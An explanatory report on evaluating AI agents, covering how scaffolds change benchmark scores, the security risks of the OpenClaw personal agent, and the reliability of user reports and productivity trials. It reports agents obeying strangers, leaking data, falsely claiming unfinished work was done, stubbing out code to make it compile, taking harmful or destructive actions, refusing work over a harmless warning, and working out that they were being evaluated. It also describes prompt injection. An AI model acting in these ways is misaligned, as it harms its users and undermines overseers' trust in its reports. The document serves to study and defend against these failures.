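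METR compared the time horizons and found no significant difference for either model. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the answer for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

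METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably doesn't for other recent ones. A result like this doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

METR looked for mistakes that might have held the commercial products back. Staff read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored them. Opus 4.5 was also limited to reading and writing 8 million tokens per run, a token being a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. In Claude Code, its results still seemed to be rising near that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

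The transcripts also suggest that the products had no advantage because people mostly use them interactively, while METR's tasks have no user to respond. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report offering to do more, though nobody was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, when a person watching would have told it to go back.

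METR acknowledged that its versions of the two products were rough and that extra prompting might have helped them moderately. It also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the variant OpenAI made for Codex. METR doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but nearly doubling it would still be a substantial gain.

### An older gap of nearly 30 points

Starace compares the 28 points with a gap of about the same size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives the figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of the problems in the paper's scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

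Pimpale and colleagues measured only the first of the two numbers in their paper. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They took the second number from a leaderboard, where another team had entered its own system. Such systems often use more computing power and often contain instructions written for that benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug and for writing tests. The 29-point gap shows how far a quick effort could fall short of a determined one in early 2025, but it doesn't separate the effects of the scaffold's design, the extra computing power and the tuning.

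On the same benchmark, the differences between scaffolds were much smaller for later models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant for better models, because a benchmark has less room for differences when every scaffold already solves about three quarters of it. On SWE-bench Pro, where scores were lower, Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

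### How all of these results can hold

One reason is the choice of tasks. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on the same 80 programming tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and in a neutral one. Neither had a clear advantage overall, but Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks that involved existing codebases and 23.7 points better on the 19 problems from programming contests. With only 19 problems, the second figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points). Still, Anthropic's scaffold would probably have come out ahead on a benchmark of contest problems and behind on one without them. METR's null result could hide opposite effects in the same way.

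An evaluator usually gains more by replacing a bad scaffold than by polishing a decent one. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems in a scaffold built for software work and 34% in a general one. METR, by contrast, started from two scaffolds that already worked well on its tasks. A scaffold's name is a poor guide to its quality, because "ReAct" describes a pattern that many different programs follow. ReAct was competitive in METR's comparison, but in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), it was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. The largest difference there was 27 points, which amounts to four tasks, since there were only 15 tasks with one attempt at each.

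Budgets can also produce or conceal a difference. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 points of each other, but their token use differed widely. With one of the models, one scaffold used about 28,000 tokens for each task it solved, while another used about 1.1 million. The scaffolds count tokens slightly differently, but this hardly explains a fortyfold difference. Vats and Golev limited each run to 15 minutes. If they had set a tight token limit instead, the scaffold that used the most tokens would have looked far less capable.

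Larger budgets have also become more useful. In March 2026, AISI wrote that until recently many models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Evaluators therefore lost little by keeping budgets small. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, found that raising the limits changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Newer models gained the most across the seven benchmarks tested, according to the technology news site The Decoder in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. METR's check with 32 million tokens is good evidence that Opus 4.5 had enough tokens for METR's tasks, but not that a newer model would.

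A scaffold can also help an agent work with a person without helping it work alone. Programmers may be right that Claude Code made them much more productive in late 2025, even if it added nothing to METR's time horizons. A good product might ask the user a useful question or show its changes clearly, but neither helps in a test with no user.

A scaffold can also make an agent more consistent, which some scores don't show. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 long AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code varied less between attempts in their makers' own scaffolds than in Claude Code, the shared scaffold. The best of the three attempts was about equally good either way, so an evaluator who reports only the best attempt would miss an improvement that someone who runs a job once would notice.

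Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing from similar evidence that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold. This is a good reason to distrust small differences on leaderboards, but comparing only close rivals guarantees that the choice of model will seem to matter little. In the 2026 survey, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised one scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%. Vats and Golev found that changing the model moved success rates by 4 to 10 points and changing the scaffold moved them by 0 to 8, though most of the scaffold differences were too small to distinguish from chance. So the scaffold can easily decide which of two similar models ranks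 first, but it is less likely to explain the progress between distant generations.

### What a score from one scaffold can claim

In Starace's test, Opus 4.7 answered about 56% of the harder GAIA questions with these tools, the ReAct loop and no reasoning mode. That result is a lower bound on the model's ability unless it had memorised the answers, which is a real concern because the answers to the questions Starace used are public. The International Network warns that models may also search for a benchmark's answers online or switch off the tests they are failing, in which case a high score is weak evidence of the ability being tested.

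Opus scored 84% in another scaffold, so 56% is not its ceiling. The 26-point gap between that 56% and GPT-5.5's 82% in the plan-first scaffold is not a fair measure of the difference between the models, because Opus also scored 82% in the plan-first scaffold.

The same reasoning limits what these experiments reveal about the elicitation gap. The difference between two scaffolds' scores is at most a lower bound on the gap for the worse one, because a third scaffold might beat both. If two scaffolds score the same, the gap could be zero, or both could be missing the same ability. Evaluators have no general correction to add to a score. The comparisons range from no clear difference to 28 points in Starace's study, and Zhang and colleagues cite one leaderboard difference of nearly 48 points.

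The choice of scaffold should depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. To compare models, Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one disclosed scaffold for all of them or running every model in every scaffold. Using a single scaffold requires fewer runs, but it may happen to suit one of the models. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators should give each model the scaffold in which it performs best, because fairness between models doesn't matter for that purpose. The International Network similarly says that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

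Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold. A large change in the score would show, with little extra work, that the result is fragile. A small change would be weaker evidence that it is robust, particularly if both scaffolds had the same token limit. It also helps to know how much effort the evaluators put into the scaffolds. Starace notes that METR, for its main paper on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did lighter work on the rest. METR treated the results as reasonable lower bounds, and the true figures could be further above those bounds for the models that got less attention.

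## Why are some of the most useful scaffolds risky to run?

A scaffold often gets more out of a model by giving it more tools, more information and more freedom to act. These same things can make the model's mistakes more harmful and give an attacker more to exploit. The best-known example is OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that Singapore's guidance covers. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it had several earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot. Less than three months after its first code appeared, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest better than use.

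### The parts of OpenClaw

The central program, called the gateway, runs continuously on the user's own computer or a rented one. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it connects a language model to chat services such as iMessage, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, so the owner can send the agent a job from a phone. But anyone else who can message the agent can also try to use its permissions. By default, the gateway ignores strangers until the owner approves them, but the owner can turn this off.

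The agent gets most of its power from access to a shell and files. With a shell, it can install a program or write one when no ready-made tool exists. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that on a personal machine OpenClaw can by default reach all local files, saved passwords and services. An agent that misunderstands a chat message can therefore run a command that deletes something.

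The browser gives the agent access to every website the owner could use, including those where the owner is already logged in. It also exposes the agent to a lot of text written by strangers.

OpenClaw's memory is a set of text files containing notes about the owner and earlier work, as well as the agent's own operating instructions. The agent can edit all of them, which is how it learns, for example, that its owner likes calendar entries in a certain format. A harmful instruction saved in these files can also remain after the chat is closed. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tests this in two stages. The agent first encounters the harmful material, then starts a new session with the same files but no record of the earlier conversation. Anything that still goes wrong in the second stage must have come through the files.

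Skills are packages of instructions that teach the agent to use a particular service, and many come from other users. They save the owner from explaining how the service works, at the price of trusting whoever wrote them. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, cite an audit of 31,132 community skills in which 26.1% had security vulnerabilities. (A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so this isn't a count of malicious skills.)

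OpenClaw can also act without receiving a message. By default, the gateway prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. As UNU's *The lobster in the machine* puts it, the agent works "all while you sleep", when nobody is there to stop it.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages

Suppose the librarian connects OpenClaw to the library's email so that it can answer questions about opening hours. The agent can look up the membership list, read any email a stranger sends, and reply. A stranger might ask for members' home addresses in an email worded to look like an instruction from the librarian. The model receives the librarian's instructions and the email in the same text, so it may follow the stranger's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and OpenClaw's developers say in their documentation that it "is not solved".

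The leak can happen only if the agent has all three powers. If it has no private data, it has nothing to reveal. If it reads only what the librarian writes, a stranger can't steer it. If it can't send anything, it can't pass the addresses on. Claw Times, a small website about OpenClaw, reports that IBM's X-Force security team identified the same three factors.

Removing one of these capabilities usually takes away something the owner wanted. For example, an agent that can't read strangers' emails can't answer them. The developers suggest a compromise, in which a separate agent without tools reads the untrusted text and passes a summary to the main agent. A cleverly written message might still distort the summary, but the agent that read it couldn't take any action itself.

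Other kinds of harm require fewer conditions. An agent can delete the wrong folder without a stranger's involvement or an internet connection. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had removed another person from a gym's waiting list, apparently to move its own user up.

### "The help and the risk are inseparable"

Brandon Wang's *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)* makes the most persuasive argument for accepting these risks, and it describes them frankly. Wang lets the agent read text messages, including the codes that banks send to confirm a login. The agent can also log into Wang's bank and use the calendar, contacts and notes. Wang compares this with employing a human assistant who works abroad and whom Wang has never met. She has the family's passport numbers and a credit card because she couldn't do her job without them.

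Wang argues that an AI needs more access for personal chores than for most office work. A chatbot can improve a paragraph that the user pastes in, but the hard part of arranging a dinner is noticing the plan in a text message, checking two calendars and finding a free table, and an agent needs access to do any of these. Restricting an agent may also hide an ability that nobody thought to look for. Wang first wanted OpenClaw to fetch web pages as text only, and still considers that safer, but the agent then couldn't have checked photographs of holiday rentals for unsuitable beds.

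The blog post *Clawdbot’s Capacity Is Less a Triumph of AI* (2026) likewise attributes much of the agent's usefulness to the desktop it runs on.

The comparison with a human assistant is imperfect because, as Wang accepts, the risks are of a different kind. A human assistant might steal, but she is unlikely to hand over the passport numbers because a restaurant's website told her to. The post is also one enthusiast's account, with no count of the jobs that went wrong.

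Wang takes several precautions with OpenClaw. It runs on a separate computer, gets a starting address for each web task and stays off social networks. It has no access to email and can't send a text message without approval. These limits weaken the third of the dangerous powers but don't remove it, because the agent can still fill in web forms and send calendar invitations. Wang also reports that "the first bits of risk led to a lot more helpfulness". If the early permissions bring most of the benefit, that is a reason to grant only a few, though Wang kept wanting to grant more.

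### What the developers say it can protect

OpenClaw's developers make modest claims for its security. Their *Security trust model* supports one "trust boundary" per gateway, meaning one person or a team whose members trust one another. If owners expect hostile users, the developers advise running separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. They also advise owners to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to consider the model, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

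OpenClaw's default settings are much less cautious than this advice. For a single trusted user, it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the developers say is intentional, and the sandbox is optional. The documentation also recommends starting with the least access that works, but the defaults give a new user something much closer to the librarian's second configuration.

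The developers also define a vulnerability narrowly. If someone tricks the agent into misusing permissions it already has, the developers usually close the report without action, unless the trick also got past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This definition is reasonable for deciding what a programmer can fix, but it leaves out the failure that worries many owners most. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor measure of how safe the agent is. Claw Times, again citing IBM, puts that number at more than 255, though a high count partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws.

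*GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (OSV, 2026), a high-severity entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns the barrier between the model and the program's own settings. The developers replaced their list of changes an agent must not make with a short list of changes it may make and blocked everything else, reasoning that the agent "is not a trusted principal".

### Six frameworks and 205 attacks

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies have built on it. Their 205 test cases fall into 13 categories, from gathering information about a network to stealing data and causing damage. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against MaxClaw, 19% against OpenClaw, 30% against ArkClaw, 41% against KimiClaw, 50% against AutoClaw and 55% against QClaw.

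The products ran different models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. OpenClaw's 19% comes from a version with GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared more closely because both were tested with Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread from one machine to another succeeded in 1 of 12 cases in OpenClaw and 8 of 12 in KimiClaw. KimiClaw runs on OpenClaw, so its settings or hosting could explain the difference as much as its design. The model also mattered. In OpenClaw, attempts to steal data succeeded in none of 15 cases with GPT-5.4 mini and in 3 of 15 with Kimi K2.5.

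An overall rate also counts mild and serious outcomes alike. About 40 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, and 26 only gathered information. The commands involved are often ones that administrators use every day to diagnose failed connections. Wang and colleagues treat information gathering as the main weakness of all six systems, because an attacker who knows the surroundings can go further. But an agent that refused every such command would be of little use for fixing a computer, so the aim shouldn't be a rate of zero.

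### ClawsBench: more instructions, more success, more unsafe actions

The attack tests measure what an agent does when someone asks it to do something harmful. ClawsBench also measures whether the agent gets ordinary office work done. Li and colleagues built imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and the chat service Slack, and checked them against the real services. After each run, a program compares the imitations' databases with their state before the run, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent.

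Twenty of the 44 tasks are ordinary work, such as updating a document, and the agent succeeds if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. The other 24 contain a trap, such as confidential figures in a report that the agent has to share. Scores on these tasks can go as low as −1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and any score below 0 counts as an unsafe action.

Li and colleagues tested six models in four scaffolds: OpenClaw, Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex. They separately varied the skills, which explain the commands for each service, and the scaffold prompt, which they call a meta prompt. This prompt has ten general rules. Five are about safety, such as ignoring instructions hidden in documents, and five are about finishing the job. Because of cost, they tested only 33 of the 44 possible conditions, with five attempts at each task and 7,224 completed runs in all.

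In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of ordinary runs that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of safety runs with an unsafe action. A dash means Li and colleagues didn't run the condition.

| Scaffold and model | Neither | Skills only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 / 0 | 22 / 18 | 26 / 17 | 39 / 23 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 / 4 | 55 / 18 | 62 / 14 | 58 / 10 |
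| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 58 / 9 | 58 / 15 | 56 / 13 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 / 0 | – | – | 63 / 23 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 1 / 0 | – | – | 53 / 7 |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5 | 3 / 0 | 48 / 29 | – | 60 / 23 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 / 0 | 26 / 48 | 27 / 13 | 41 / 33 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 / 1 | 56 / 21 | 59 / 15 | 61 / 13 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 / 1 | – | – | 64 / 23 |
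| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 7 / 0 | – | – | 55 / 21 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 30 / 10 | – | – | 59 / 10 |

With neither kind of help, most agents were safe because they could do very little. Between 39% and 65% of those runs ended within three steps, often with the agent wrongly replying that it had no access to email. This supports Brandon Wang's point about people who judge AI by a restricted version of it.

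Skills alone made the agents much more capable but also more dangerous. The prompt alone did the same, even though half its rules are about safety, presumably because an agent can only do harm once it starts acting. For the stronger models, either one alone brought nearly all the gain in success that the two brought together.

Li and colleagues conclude that skills raise the rate of unsafe actions and that the prompt counteracts this. In Gemini CLI, skills alone added 48 points and the prompt alone added 13. Simple addition would give 61, but the rate with both was 33. Statistical tests confirmed this counteracting effect in two of the five combinations that had all four conditions. Adding the prompt to the skills lowered the unsafe rate in four of the six possible comparisons and raised it in the other two, so the prompt is at best a partial remedy.

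When the same model got both kinds of help, its success rate rose in all eleven combinations and its unsafe rate rose in ten. But when different models had the same full help in OpenClaw, those with higher success rates did not consistently have higher or lower unsafe rates. Opus 4.6 had the most successes and tied for the most unsafe actions, GLM-5 was close to it on both, and Flash-Lite matched their unsafe rate with far fewer successes. None of the differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the data can't establish that a more capable model is safer or more dangerous.

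More useful scaffolds were not always riskier. In Claude Code, adding the prompt to Sonnet's skills raised its success rate from 56% to 61% and cut its unsafe rate from 21% to 13%. The uncertainty is large, but better instructions might sometimes improve both success and safety.

GPT-5.4 had the safest-looking result, 7% in OpenClaw, partly because it refused to do some of the work. It stopped in 39 runs because the imitation service displayed a warning that authentication was off. In Codex, the same model continued despite the same warning. Under METR's procedure, an evaluator would probably call the 39 failures spurious.

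Some of the worst results involved no attacker. Asked to do a one-time inbox cleanup, Opus created more than 23 filters that would send future mail to the bin. In another task, a legal document barred staff from amending contracts until clients had been notified. Sonnet classified this warning as one of the hidden instructions that its safety rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

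The percentages don't predict what an owner will see in everyday use, because Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations. There is also no human score to compare the percentages with. Li and colleagues wrote the prompt after studying failures on mostly the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. They say OpenClaw blocks all but six shell commands by default, but according to its developers' current documentation, commands run without approval. The version or the settings may explain the difference, and results from the stricter configuration may not hold for someone who installs OpenClaw today.

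### Why evaluators run it anyway

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by building a small, tidy scaffold, but that scaffold might lack what makes the popular one capable. On *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a programming benchmark for agents of this kind, changing the scaffold moved scores by 27.4 percentage points, nearly as much as changing the model. Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, so *WildClawBench* runs OpenClaw on jobs that need 10 to 60 or more tool calls, such as arranging a meeting over several rounds of email. The best score on this benchmark so far is 67.2%.

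The other reason to test OpenClaw is that people already use it. Shapira and colleagues argue that existing safety tests are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use, while agents like OpenClaw are already widely deployed. So they ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that its owner can delete. The agents also had their own email accounts and a private chat server. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners or disclosed sensitive information, and several reported finishing a job they hadn't finished. The agents also resisted some of the attacks.

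One such failure proves that it can happen, but the study wasn't designed to estimate how often. The scaffold's bugs also affected the results. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, and people had to help with the installation, so most actions began with a human request. A popular but buggy scaffold can therefore make an agent look less independent than it would be in a better one.

AISI has also run OpenClaw. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how AISI asked the agent to find out what it could about a test from the inside. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI, inferred who was operating it and worked out part of the institute's research history.

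### A disposable machine and dummy accounts

The model and the scaffold can be identical in a test and in real use, but the harm from a mistake differs, and so do the people it affects. If an agent in a test leaks the password to an invented account, the evaluator deletes the account. If it wipes the disk, the evaluator restores a saved copy and has learned about a failure. If a librarian's agent leaks the real membership list, the librarian has to write to two hundred people.

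A separate machine provides only part of this protection. Brandon Wang runs OpenClaw on a spare computer, which keeps it away from the files on any other machine, but it can still open a real bank account. For agents that colleagues share, OpenClaw's developers recommend separate accounts as well as a separate machine, and warn against signing in to personal accounts. But much of the usefulness Wang describes in his post comes from personal accounts. A test with a dummy inbox may underestimate both how much the agent can help and how much harm it can do, because the inbox has no ten-year correspondence for the agent to draw on or disclose.

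Evaluators balance realism and safety differently. *ZoneClaw* uses isolated containers with local imitations of email and chat. *LivePI* (2026) runs OpenClaw on a rented cloud server, where it can send email to outside addresses and has working tools for a cryptocurrency wallet. The *LivePI* setup is closer to what owners do, but its safety depends more on the evaluators having anticipated everything the agent could reach.

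A test on a machine connected to the internet can harm other people even if the evaluator owns every account. For example, an agent using an invented gym member's account can still take a real person off a waiting list.

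## What can user reports show about autonomous performance?

Most people who run an agent give it a job without ever testing it, and some of them later tell others how it went. An accurate report of success proves that the agent can do the job, even if every laboratory attempt has failed, because repeated failure can't prove that the agent is unable to do it.

However, a report of a single success usually leaves out important details. A librarian who writes to a colleague about the program that repaired itself over lunch probably doesn't mention two earlier failed runs, a hint about leap years, or the bill, and may not say whether anyone checked the repair. An owner could also honestly report a success that never happened because they believed an agent's false report, like those Shapira and colleagues got from OpenClaw agents.

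### A thousand attempts, twenty posts

Suppose people give an agent the same hard task 1,000 times, and it succeeds in 2% of the attempts. Half of the people who see it succeed post about it, but only 1% of those who see it fail do, because a failure is less interesting to share.

| Result | Attempts | Share posted | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Failure | 980 | 1% | about 10 |

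About half of the posts describe a success, although the agent succeeds only 2% of the time. Even though nobody lied or misremembered anything, a reader who treated the posts as a fair sample would overestimate the success rate by a factor of about 25.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely people are to post a success than a failure. The agent succeeded 20 times and failed 980 times, so the odds of success were 1 to 49. A success is 50 times as likely to be posted as a failure, so the odds among the posts are about 50 to 49. Readers could work out the true odds if they knew that factor of 50, but they rarely know it. If people were equally likely to post a success or a failure, the same nearly even split would mean that the agent worked about half the time.

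Counting the posts doesn't help much either. If ten times as many people try the job next month, the number of success stories rises from 10 to 100 without any improvement in the agent. OpenClaw attracted a huge audience within a few months, so impressive stories about it would have multiplied even if the software hadn't changed.

A single person can produce the same distortion. Someone who tries a task 50 times at a 2% success rate has a 64% chance of at least one success, and may post only that one. Failures can also be overreported, because an agent that deletes a mailbox makes a better story than one that files an email correctly. Reports of dramatic failures are therefore no better than reports of successes as a guide to how often something happens.

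### An errand, a public codebase and a company's own product

Some reports give readers much more to check than others. Brandon Wang's enthusiastic post about OpenClaw, a good example of the early anecdotes, is specific about the jobs the agent did, but outsiders can't inspect the evidence, which is in Wang's text messages, calendar and bank account. Wang discloses some of the steering, such as approving text messages before the agent sends them. The post is decent evidence that an agent with this much access can arrange a dinner, but almost none about how often it would make a mistake such as booking the wrong evening.

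A report on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is far easier to check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work alone, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once.

Supervising the agents was close to a full-time job. Before the work began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. The agents practised on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

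About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had the instructions changed. Later, when the goal was to get all the code to compile into a program the computer can run, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process, and had the advantage of having written the first version of Bun.

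Outsiders can inspect much of the result because the code and its history of thousands of changes are public. Programmers outside the project counted more than 13,000 passages marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler gives fewer guarantees about memory, and Sumner gives a similar figure. Sumner also wrote that Claude Code had used the new version since June. Willison looked inside a personal copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released, which supports the claim.

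Bun also had an unusually good way to check the translation. Its tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. They make more than a million individual checks on each of the three operating systems for which Sumner gives figures, and Sumner reports that the agents neither skipped nor deleted any. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, a necessary step had ended up inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. Bun worked in the developers' builds and failed in the released one. (The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the old one.)

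The claimed saving is harder to verify. Sumner puts the AI cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody ran that comparison. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can end up taking more than two years, so Sumner's estimate could well be too low. Sumner also writes that without AI the team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the labour in his estimate isn't what Bun saved.

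Sumner also discloses a conflict of interest. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner and supplied a model it had not yet released. Readers also cannot know how many equally ambitious projects other people abandoned without writing about them.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was even larger. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, with around $120,000 in AI costs and roughly three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, gives the original account in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026).

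GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The three weeks don't include their time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the new code arrived in 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that colleagues can inspect before accepting them. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so it isn't surprising that no human read all of the code, as Jovanović points out.

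Toub's team got another kind of check by replacing one component at a time and shipping 135 releases along the way. Users could run into mistakes in each release while most of the old program was still in place. Sumner translated everything before merging any of it, which was quicker but meant he relied more on tests to catch mistakes.

Outsiders can run the finished Copilot software, but they must rely largely on Toub, whose employer sells Copilot, for the bill, the hours and the estimated saving. Press articles that repeat his estimate add little, because they all depend on the same source. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), for example, quotes Toub's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

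Both rewrites are also the kind of job that suits agents best. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, so an agent can check whether the two behave alike. The agent can still miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. An agent designing a new product has no old program to check against, so neither rewrite is much evidence of how well it would do.

### Feeling faster

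Even honest users with nothing to promote can misjudge how much an agent helped. The best-known evidence comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. According to the conference series AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. Each developer brought about 16 real tasks from their normal work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

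The jobs took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers would have put it at about 80. The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from the speedup the developers believed they had.

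To estimate how much time AI has saved, a developer has to guess how long the same job would have taken without it. People can get that guess wrong even when they remember the work accurately, so the error wasn't simply bad memory.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025, but the warning about self-reports still matters because people continue to rely on them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value as well as speed. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to build an attractive dashboard very quickly but might not have bothered with one otherwise. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey has the same problem as the 20 posts.

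METR had already started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 developers from the first trial, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero effect, and METR doesn't trust the central estimates either. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some declined to join. The pay cut from $150 an hour in the first trial probably led more of them to decline. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without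 AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving will be about 14%. Online posts overrepresent an agent's successes, whereas the trial data were missing the most successful uses.

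An outside reanalysis of METR's published data gives this explanation some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations were therefore somewhat predictive, and the speedup was probably larger on the tasks they withheld than on the ones they submitted.

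The trial's time measurements had also become less meaningful. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. Others said the quality of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident, stating that the data suggest a "material acceleration". The more cautious statement fits the numbers better. The trial was meant to replace self-reports, but the belief that the true effect was larger than the measured one depends heavily on what developers told METR about their choices.

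### Usage records

A computer can record what an agent did, when it did it and when the user stepped in, which removes some of the guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tries this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026.

The analysis compares two times for each person and day. The first is a language model's estimate, based on a shortened transcript, of how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. The second is the time the person actually spent, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If someone typed during six such periods, or one hour, and the model estimates six hours for the same work, the time savings factor is 6.

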